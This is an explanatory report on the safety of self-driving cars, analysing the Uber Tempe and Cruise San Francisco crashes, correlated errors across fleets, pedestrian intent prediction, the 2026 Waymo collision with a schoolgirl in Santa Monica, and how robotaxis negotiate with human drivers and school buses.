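At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator at the wheel to supervise, so it was not driverless in the sense that today's robotaxis are. The road was dry and lit, but had no crosswalk at that point.

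NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes the software's output second by second:

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two above |
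| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was still over 100 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but the software mishandled the data. It predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. The software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary.

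Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's past positions and treated her as a new object, though she was crossing the road the whole time. A human driver who was unsure whether a dark shape was a cyclist or a pedestrian would still remember that it was moving towards her lane.

The constant relabelling stemmed from the system's design. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. According to the final report, however, the software could have predicted such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" throughout. IIHS wrote that the system eventually identified Herzberg correctly, but the NTSB's data show that it never did.

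The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it held back the brakes for the next second. Uber's engineers had built in this pause for any emergency because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over, but the system did not alert her that the pause had started.

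When the second was up, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared, starting 0.3 seconds after the software predicted the collision, it would have hit her at roughly 27 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking about two seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that she would stay out of its lane.

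The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The crash was partly an ordinary case of human distraction, but Uber's design relied on the operator to catch the software's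 errors, and the company rarely checked whether she was watching.

Uber's earlier record gave little warning, because it suggested that the fleet's main problem was other people's driving. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid. Uber reported that when it ran the sensor data from Tempe through the new version, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the changes worked for this crash, but weaker evidence that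 the software would handle other unusual scenes, because Uber's engineers knew exactly which case the new version had to handle.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody aboard waited at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove across the intersection. On the far side, a woman was crossing the street against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

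The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Most of the technical detail comes from *Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2023), a report Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and published with many passages redacted. It came out with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both documents put Cruise in the best possible light.

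At first, the software labelled the woman correctly and predicted that she would clear its lane in time, which she did. Because of that prediction, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still walking in front of it. Koopman argues that this may have broken California's rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path, not for collisions between other road users or where someone might land after one. Once the Nissan had hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before the Cruise car hit her, because something was occupying the space ahead.

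Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent thinks the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the car did. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the car would have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane. Koopman relies on that calculation when he says the car had time to stop, but braking then would have required an instant reaction to her landing. The better criticism is that the car did not react during the two seconds of warning it had before she landed.

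Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds, slightly more than the 2.9 available. This comparison is too pessimistic, because a braking car would take longer than 2.9 seconds to reach her. By a rough calculation, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact within 2 seconds would have stopped about 3 metres short of her, and one who took 3 seconds would have hit her. Exponent notes that some drivers would not have reacted to that impact at all.

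Exponent says that an alert human driver would have known she had hit something and would have found out what it was before driving on.

The Cruise car's software detected the collision but got the location wrong. It estimated the point of impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. By then the woman was so close to the car that its lidar could pick up only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact.

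That error determined how the car responded. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it was programmed to respond more mildly, by pulling over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabeled in its map, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not label or track them. The car stopped early only because her body held back a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel rotation put the software into a fault mode. Quinn Emanuel found that the car might otherwise have driven on for up to 100 feet. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

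Pulling over is normally a good rule. Koopman suggests, plausibly, that Cruise may have favoured clearing the road because of public criticism it got when its cars blocked streets in San Francisco.

### Do coding errors replace driving errors?

Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics and human factors, argues that taking the driver away replaces errors at the wheel with errors in coding and training. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

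1. Removing the driver removes only the errors that happen at the wheel.
2. People still write the code, choose the training examples, label the maps and set the thresholds, and they make mistakes in all of these.
3. Testing cannot find every such mistake, because nobody can list in advance every scene that a car will meet.
4. Some of the remaining mistakes will therefore cause crashes, including crashes that a human driver would not have had.

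The Uber and Cruise crashes support each step of this argument. Someone at Uber decided that the software should erase an object's history when it gave the object a new label, and Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of a lane. Neither company had tested for the situation in which its car crashed.

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car. In both cases, the programs mostly did what their designers had specified, but the specification did not fit the scene. "Coding error" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what went wrong. Koopman calls it a functional insufficiency, a term from safety engineering. Such errors are harder to find than ordinary bugs because checking the program against its specification does not reveal them.

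The conclusion that new kinds of crash will happen doesn't imply that driverless cars will crash as much as people do. For that, the new errors would have to cause at least as many crashes as the old ones did, and only crash rates can settle whether they do. For Waymo, they don't appear to, since its injury crash rate is well below the human one. That rate includes every crash the company reported, including those caused by its own coding and training errors. The question remains open for deaths and for the other operators.

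*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 blog post by the security writer Schneier, presents two opposing views of driverless cars. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times called the cars a public health breakthrough and compared them to a drug that works so well that researchers stop the trial early and give it to everyone. Critics with a forthcoming book replied that regulators would halt a drug trial if it had led to as many deaths and injuries as driverless cars have. They reject the defence that human drivers would have caused some of these deaths and injuries anyway.

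Their objection is weak as it stands. Patients die in many drug trials, especially trials of cancer drugs, and the researchers ask whether more die with the drug than without it. Crash rates let us compare driverless cars with human drivers in the same way.

An important difference is that a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while a driving system's software changes. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions driving in a growing number of cities. Most of what works carries over from one version to the next, so much of the evidence from earlier miles still applies, even though each new version strictly starts with no miles of its own. That evidence is weakest on flaws introduced by the latest update.

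### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Suppose a thousand people drive through an awkward junction, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious error. If a thousand driverless cars running the same program drive through instead, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a flaw in the program makes every car commit a serious error, and otherwise none of them do.

The expected number of errors is the same:

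1,000 drivers × 0.001 = 1

0.001 × 1,000 cars + 0.999 × 0 = 1

The spread is very different:

| Errors at the junction | A thousand drivers | A thousand cars with one program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| One to four | 62.9% | 0% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 0.1% (all thousand cars err) |

The human drivers will probably make an error or two and are very unlikely to make more than a handful. The cars, which share a program, will almost certainly make none, but they have a small chance of making a thousand. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is about 1 for the drivers and about 32 for the cars.

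Real cases fall between these extremes. If n cars each have a chance p of erring, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then

variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Independent drivers have ρ = 0, and the shared program has ρ = 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 3.3.

Human errors aren't fully independent. Black ice, fog or a badly placed sign can lead one driver after another into the same mistake, and in Austin five other vehicles passed the same school bus as a Waymo car did. But people differ in eyesight, caution and experience, so they rarely all make the same mistake. Cars with the same software have the same weaknesses, and may, for instance, enter the same closed lanes one after another.

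Because of this wide spread, a clean crash record is weaker evidence of safety for a fleet with shared software than for a thousand separate people. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the fleet in the example has no errors at the junction and looks better than the drivers, although its expected number of errors is the same. The concern fades as a fleet drives more miles in more places, because a common flaw would have caused errors by then, but it remains for rare scenes. Uber's Volvos all ran the same software as the car in Tempe, so every car had the same gap before somebody crossed the road in a way that exposed it.

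Some failures also do more harm when they happen at the same time. Ten cars stalling on different days are a nuisance, but if they all stall on the same evening, they can block a street to ambulances.

A flaw can affect every car in a fleet. The usual reply is that a repair also reaches every car, and that a company can stop the whole fleet within minutes of finding a flaw.

Stopping the flawed cars early can greatly reduce the expected number of errors. Suppose they reach the junction at a rate of one a minute, and the company notices the flaw and stops them after an hour. Then 60 cars err instead of 1,000, and the expected number of errors falls from 1 to 0.06, while the thousand human drivers still average 1. If the company takes more than 17 hours to notice, it prevents no errors, because all the cars have already passed through.

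So the strength of the reply depends on how quickly the company notices and admits the error, and on whether the repair works. Repairs do not always work the first time. The Austin car, for example, passed the school bus a month after Waymo's recall.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after Herzberg's death and did not resume for nine months. Cruise kept its cars on the road after its crash. According to Koopman, its chief executive justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare event, and the company did not volunteer to regulators that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November.

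## Pedestrians and the reading of intentions

City drivers constantly predict what pedestrians will do, mostly without noticing. An Uber test car in Tempe tracked Elaine Herzberg for more than five seconds before hitting her, but its software never detected that she was crossing the road. Driverless cars seem to handle ordinary cases well, since Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers predicts. The hard cases are people who give little sign of what they will do and people hidden behind a parked car.

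### What counts as an interaction

Road safety researchers have traditionally spoken of a conflict only when two road users would collide unless one changed course. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser concept, the space-sharing conflict, which exists when an observer can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same part of the road at the same time in the near future. The two may never be on a collision course, because one may slow down early enough to avoid it.

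An interaction is a situation in which at least two road users change their behaviour because their paths conflict. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb for a car to pass, and the driver neither slows nor looks at her, only she has adjusted, so there is no interaction. It does count as an interaction if the driver has seen her and looks away on purpose to show that he won't yield.

Whether a conflict exists depends on the observer. A driver who expects the man at the kerb with his phone to step out sees a conflict, but the man hasn't noticed the car, so for him there is none. A bystander who thinks the man has heard the car might call it a possible conflict. Each road user has to act on their own view, and a driving system can act only on what its sensors and software provide.

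Markkula and colleagues also distinguish implicit from explicit communication. Implicit communication is behaviour that changes how a road user moves or what they can see, and also tells other people something. Explicit communication tells other people something without changing the road user's movement or view.

| Behaviour | What others can take from it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A car slows well before a crossing | it will let them go first | implicit |
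| A pedestrian puts a foot on the road | she is about to cross | implicit |
| A driver turns her head towards a pedestrian | she has seen him | implicit |
| A pedestrian raises a hand | thanks, or a request to stop | explicit |
| A driver flashes the headlights | "go ahead", or "I'm going first" | explicit |

Eye contact counts as an implicit signal, because people also look at others to see them. The last row shows that explicit signals can be unclear. Earlier studies had recorded drivers flashing their headlights both when giving way and when refusing to.

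A human driver's head and eyes show roughly where her attention is, but a driverless car's sensors don't visibly turn towards anyone. Unless the car has an external display (lights, text or sounds that signal what it is doing), it can show that it has detected somebody only by how it moves.

### How often people signal to each other

Road authorities in California and Arizona have advised pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers before crossing. If people settle most crossings with looks and waves, a car with nobody at the wheel lacks an important way to communicate with pedestrians.

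*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports observations made in November and December 2017 at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich, all without traffic lights and nearly all with a speed limit of 50 km/h. One observer watched a pedestrian while another watched the driver of the approaching car. They recorded 989 crossings and kept the 701 in which the pedestrian and the car reached the shared space at about the same time.

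| Site | Interactions | Car slowed for the pedestrian | Pedestrian slowed or stopped first | Pedestrian gestured | Driver gestured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds junction | 200 | 30% | 85% | 4% | 2% |
| Athens junction | 211 | 17% | 56% | 4% | 3% |
| Munich junction | 107 | 21% | 78% | 4% | 10% |
| Munich traffic island | 87 | 11% | 99% | 11% | 6% |
| Munich street, no crossing | 25 | 0% | 96% | 0% | no data |
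| Munich zebra crossing | 71 | 73% | 66% | 13% | 5% |

Nobody sounded a horn, and two drivers flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. Drivers and pedestrians relied mostly on movement to read each other's intentions, along with the rules of the road. Cars slowed for pedestrians far more often at the zebra crossing, where pedestrians have priority, than anywhere else.

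The team also questioned 144 of the pedestrians just after they crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they used no information from the driver. Most people relied on the car's speed and distance, and 27% said they used eye contact to show that they meant to cross.

The figures on gestures are probably a little low. The observers did not record what the driver's hands were doing in about a third of the interactions, presumably because they could not see into the car. They also planned to record eye contact, but dropped it after a pilot study because nobody could tell with confidence when it had happened. So the only evidence on eye contact is what people remembered doing, and they may easily have forgotten a glance.

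Other research is divided on whether eye contact matters. Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Dey and Terken which found that eye contact plays no major role and that explicit signals are "rare to non-existent", but they also list three studies in which eye contact did matter. Speed may explain some of the disagreement. A pedestrian has to judge a car travelling at 50 km/h while it is still too far away for her to see the driver's face. The Leeds researchers saw slightly more explicit signalling when they repeated the exercise in a station car park, where cars move slowly, according to the University of Leeds' *interACT* page on the project.

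This is mostly good news for driving systems. Cameras, lidar and radar measure movement very well, and a car that slows early and visibly gives pedestrians the signal they rely on most. But over a working day, a robotaxi will still meet some pedestrians who gesture, about six in every hundred who cross at these rates. Those are likely to be the awkward cases in which movement alone has not settled who goes first. Two people who have both stopped can settle it with a wave, but a driverless car that has stopped for someone who is waiting for it to go has fewer ways to resolve the situation.

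### How a driving system predicts a crossing

The simplest way to predict a pedestrian's movement is to assume that they will keep the same speed and direction, which the software estimates from their recent positions. This works well over the next second or two for someone in mid-stride, but it fails for someone standing at the kerb who is about to cross, because their speed is zero and the software predicts that they will stay there.

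To predict crossings better, the software needs signs that come before the movement. Markkula and colleagues list several that earlier field studies had linked to crossing, including a change of walking pace, a slight shift towards the road, a foot on the street, and a look at the car. Software can detect some of these signs by estimating the position of a person's head, shoulders and legs from a camera image. It can also use the setting, since a person beside a zebra crossing is more likely to cross than one waiting at a bus stop.

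A neural network usually combines all this. Engineers train it on recorded traffic by showing it the first few seconds of a scene and adjusting it to give more probability to what each person then did.

Even a good predictor gives many false alarms, because most people standing at a kerb don't step into the path of a car. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 do, and that the software flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 (the numbers are invented). It then raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its alarms are right:

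18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27

A car that braked hard at every alarm would do so needlessly nearly three times out of four, and following drivers might run into it. Uber's engineers had the same worry when they built in their one-second pause. Slowing down early, as for the man at the kerb, is much less disruptive. Covering 50 metres at 15 mph instead of 25 takes about three seconds longer, a delay short enough to accept even for the many people who never step into the road.

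Whether the man crosses also depends on what the car does. If he looks up and sees it slowing, he is more likely to cross, and if it keeps its speed he will probably wait. A single probability that he crosses averages over both cases. Many systems predict before they plan, so the forecast doesn't account for the plan the car then chooses. A system can instead forecast his response to each plan separately, but this takes more computing and needs training data in which drivers did different things in similar scenes.

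In a lecture, Markkula (2021) said that models trained on traffic recordings produced realistic routine traffic, but that near-crashes are very rare in such recordings. He also asked how anyone would know whether the models had captured the subtleties of people negotiating with each other at close range. He proposed adding models of how people perceive and decide, tested in controlled experiments, because understanding a mechanism gives some basis for predicting behaviour in situations that nobody has recorded.

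Fleets have since collected far more driving data, which helps with everyday scenes and near misses. It helps much less with the seconds before a serious collision, because such collisions are rare. Simulated pedestrians may have the same weakness, since they are also models.

The software can predict paths only for people it has detected. A child hidden behind a tall car is not on its list of objects, so it predicts no paths for her. To allow for her, the system has to account for places it can't see, for example by treating the gap between two stopped cars as a spot where someone might step out and choosing its speed accordingly.

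### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes such a case. At about 8:30 on a clear, dry Friday morning, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left and drove north along 24th Street with nobody aboard.

Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She hurried across the road through the gap between that vehicle and the one ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban, which is a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner, near the headlight.

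The girl fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital by ambulance. The car stopped almost at once. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later told the car to move to the kerb.

The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit the pedestrian, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would have covered in roughly two seconds. She was crossing from the car's left to its right and had passed nearly all of its front when it hit her, so she would have been clear if the car had arrived slightly later.

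Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). NHTSA (2026), which opened its own investigation five days after the crash, noted other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. In both accounts, a line of stopped vehicles outside a school at drop-off time hid a child who was getting out of one of them.

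### The attentive-driver benchmark

The NTSB's account gives no impact speed. Waymo's blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. The company says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. It also says, based on its own peer-reviewed model, that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

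If both figures are right, the difference is valuable, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 6 mph, a car carries less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

The post does not name the model. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, takes the claim to be consistent with a Waymo benchmark called NIEON, for "Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the cONflict". The benchmark represents a much better driver than average, one who is sober and never looks away from the hazard. It assumes she responds with a human reaction time once the hazard is visible, and is used to calculate whether she avoids the collision and, if not, her impact speed.

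Waymo has released no video of the crash, and The Robot Report, a robotics news site, pointed out that this makes the 14 mph figure hard to verify. But the two speeds can at least be checked against each other. A car that travels at v, takes t to react and then brakes at a will hit something D ahead of it at a speed w, where

w² = v² − 2a(D − vt)

At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. So the imagined driver began to brake about 2.3 metres later than the car did, a delay of only 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

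If the car took 0.3 seconds to react, the model's driver took about 0.6, which is a surprisingly small difference and very quick for a person who did not expect a child. Somebody who needed 1.2 seconds would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph before braking. The car may have taken longer than 0.3 seconds, or the model may assume that people brake differently. But on these numbers, Waymo does not appear to have chosen a slow driver to make its car look good.

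### Reacting fast and slowing early

The comparison's weak point is that the model's driver is evidently also travelling at about 17 mph when the girl appears. Koopman argues that a careful and competent driver would have seen the school, the children, the crossing guard and the stopped cars, and slowed down before the girl appeared. In his words, a child appearing from between cars at that hour is "not an exotic, unexpected event".

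Stopping distances show how much this matters. They use the formula from the example at the kerb, again with braking at 7 metres per second squared:

| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | 17 mph | 0.3 s | 2.3 m | 4.1 m | 6.4 m |
| Person | 17 mph | 1.2 s | 9.1 m | 4.1 m | 13.2 m |
| Person | 10 mph | 1.2 s | 5.4 m | 1.4 m | 6.8 m |
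| Driving system | 10 mph | 0.3 s | 1.3 m | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |

At the same speed, the person needs about twice as much road to stop as the driving system. If she slows to 10 mph and the system does not, she needs almost the same distance, although her reflexes are four times slower. A driver can slow down before the child comes into view but can react only afterward, and can be good at one and bad at the other. In *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman gave Axios the example of young drivers, who have quicker reflexes than older drivers but much worse safety records.

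Waymo's own figures suggest how little slowing would have been enough. The car braked from 17 to 6 mph in the room that it had. In the same room, with the same brakes and reaction time, it would have come to a full stop from any speed up to

√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

This calculation does not depend on the braking rate. It slightly underestimates the threshold speed for stopping in time, because a slower car also travels less distance before its brakes take effect. At 15 mph, the limit in force 40 feet earlier, the car would have stopped before hitting the pedestrian. The hypothetical human driver, who reacts slightly more slowly, would have stopped in time from about 13 or 14 mph. Waymo's speeds are approximate, but rounding them either way does not bring the car's threshold below 15 mph.

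This supports Koopman's complaint that the benchmark leaves out the most useful thing a driver could have done, but it doesn't show that most people would have done it. No one has published how fast people drive past that school in the morning, and many may go faster than 17 mph. Koopman compares the car with a careful driver and Waymo compares it with an attentive one, but real drivers aren't always careful or attentive.

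The 17 mph is also hard to interpret. It was 8 mph below the limit, which could mean that the software had detected the risk and slowed the car, or equally that the car had only just turned the corner and was still speeding up. Koopman assumes that the car did not adapt, on the grounds that Waymo would have mentioned it if it had. It is fair to expect that Waymo would have publicised this, but its silence is thin evidence of what the software did. Missy Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the car.

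Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a Zoox robotaxi on another city street hit the door of a parked car as its driver opened it, possibly injuring the driver's hand. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, and in the last second it may have been. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have noticed someone sitting in the newly parked car and moved over or slowed down in case the door opened.

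Engineers could make a driving system slow down in such places, but they would have to decide where. A car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop for a child who appears 3 metres ahead only if it is going about 10 mph or slower. A robotaxi that drove at 10 mph past every row of parked cars would be useless in most cities, and it would infuriate the drivers behind it. On a 100-metre block beside a school, however, driving at 10 mph instead of 17 adds about nine seconds.

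The few places where slowing is worthwhile are hard to tell from the many that look alike to the sensors. A gap between two stopped cars outside a school looks the same at 8:30 on a school day as at eleven on a Sunday. A parent knows the difference without thinking, but a driving system needs the school's location and hours in its map, or training data from which it has learned that children are likely to appear near queues outside schools.

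NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the hour, the school and the children nearby, which is closer to Koopman's test than to Waymo's. It is also examining how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and whether it keeps to the speed limits there. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the investigation in November but reported no outcome. It mainly covered a new NHTSA inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, opened because most of the recorded school bus violations happened after the company said it had finished repairing its software.

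## Negotiating with human drivers and obeying people who direct traffic

Drivers settle most conflicts with each other as they do with pedestrians, by moving a little and watching what the other person does. Traffic law covers the common cases but leaves gaps. At a four-way stop in most American states, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right. If four arrive together, every driver has somebody on her right, so under the rule all four must wait. Usually, within seconds, one of them rolls forward half a metre, the others stay put, and she goes.

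### Small movements

The roll works because she can take it back. If another driver sets off at the same moment, both can stop and try again.

To merge, a driver matches the speed of the next lane, indicates and drifts towards the line. The driver behind the gap either eases off to let her in or closes up to keep her out. When two cars meet on a street with parked cars on both sides and room for only one car between them, the driver nearer a space usually pulls into it to let the other through. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that drivers use nods and waves to take turns when traffic lights fail, and he calls driving a social behaviour as much as a matter of rules.

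In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) analysed publicly uploaded videos of Waymo's cars and of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system with a person at the wheel. Some cars failed to yield to other road users, and some failed to go when others had yielded to them. In one video, a family at the kerb waves a car on, but it stops beside them, waits, and moves off just as they give up and start to cross.

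When a car stops, other people take it as an invitation to go, so a car that halts because of uncertainty in its software looks like one that is giving way. These videos show how such misunderstandings happen but not how often, since people tend to upload unusual moments. They also predate several years of software changes.

### The price of waiting

Suppose a car is waiting to turn from a side street onto a main road, where cars pass at random at a rate of q per second. It goes when it sees a gap of at least τ seconds. If nobody on the main road slows down to let it in, its average wait is

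W = (e^(qτ) − 1 − qτ) / q

With 900 cars an hour on the main road, q is 0.25.

| Gap the car insists on | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 25 seconds |

A car that requires a nine-second gap in traffic instead of a five-second one waits five times as long to pull out. On a busier road the wait grows even more, and drivers queuing behind may start to take risks. Hesitating in the middle of a junction is worse, because another driver may hit the stopped car.

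Operators therefore have good reasons to make their cars more assertive, meaning willing to accept smaller gaps and to move first when priority is unclear. *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Waymo had begun reprogramming its cars to drive less passively by December 2025. There is little public evidence about the effects of this change. Waymo's crash figures are cumulative, so they don't separate the miles before the change from the miles after it.

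One incident from November 2026 does look like misplaced assertiveness. Police in California sometimes slow a whole freeway by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on, so crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a Waymo car that tried to overtake one of these rolling roadblocks and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. Hogan had never heard of rolling roadblocks when he first encountered one, but he stayed behind the police car. Nobody has shown that the 2025 changes caused the Waymo car's behaviour, which could equally have come from software that had no category for rolling roadblocks.

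### The freezing problem

A very cautious planner can become unable to move. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this failure in *Unfreezing the Robot*, a study of robots navigating crowds. The usual method was to predict where each person would go and then look for a path that avoided everyone. In a dense crowd the planner found no such path, so the robot stood still or made pointless detours, even though people got through the same crowd without trouble.

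The same thing can happen to a car. Suppose it wants to join a lane of traffic moving at 25 mph, with 22 metres of clear road between one car and the next. Its software predicts each car's speed with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, which means that t seconds from now each car could be about 2t metres ahead of its predicted position or 2t metres behind it. A planner that avoids all of those positions loses 2t metres from each end of the gap:

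free space = 22 − 4t

The predicted gap shrinks to 14 metres after two seconds and 6 metres after four. Soon after that a 5-metre car no longer fits, so a merge that takes five seconds looks impossible at every point along the lane. But the gaps won't actually close, because the drivers in the lane keep adjusting their speed to stay apart.

Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each car, the aim of much earlier work, don't address the cause of the problem. If the cars in the lane are 4 metres apart and will stay 4 metres apart, even a perfect forecast shows no room for a 5-metre car. People merge into traffic like that every day because the driver behind makes room when they nose in.

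So they built a model that predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. When the robot plans to move forward, the model predicts that other people will probably step aside slightly. They tested it on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, where it did about as well as the real walkers or better. A planner that only reduced the uncertainty in its predictions was still far too cautious. However, the recorded people could not react to the robot, so the test could not check the reactions that the method relies on.

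### Presuming too much

A planner that counts on others to make room can be wrong about them. Suppose that going first saves b seconds if the other driver gives way, and costs the equivalent of c seconds if he does not, because somebody has to brake hard or worse. Going is worthwhile only if the probability p that he gives way satisfies

p > c / (b + c)

With b at 10 and c at 190, the threshold is 0.95. If the model estimates p, the probability that the other driver yields, at 0.97 when the true figure is 0.90, the car goes every time, and one time in ten the other driver doesn't yield. An ordinary planner that misjudges the other car still has the space it left around that car, but this planner has given up that space because it predicts that the other driver will restore it.

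Like the driver at the four-way stop, a sensible driverless car moves slowly and commits only when it sees the other car slowing. At 3 mph, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and hard braking, it needs about half a metre to stop, so a wrong guess does very little harm. At 10 mph it needs nearly 3 metres, which may be all the room it has in a junction.

Software can also misjudge what another person wants when the car is not forcing its way into traffic. In 2025, a fault of this kind led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses.

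### The school bus recall

When an American school bus stops in the road, it flashes red lights and swings out a sign on an arm. Other traffic must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back, because children may be crossing.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It paused, steered around the front of the bus, past an extended barrier arm and near children getting off, and then drove the full length of the bus's left side, past the stop arm. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation based on a media report of this one incident. The agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

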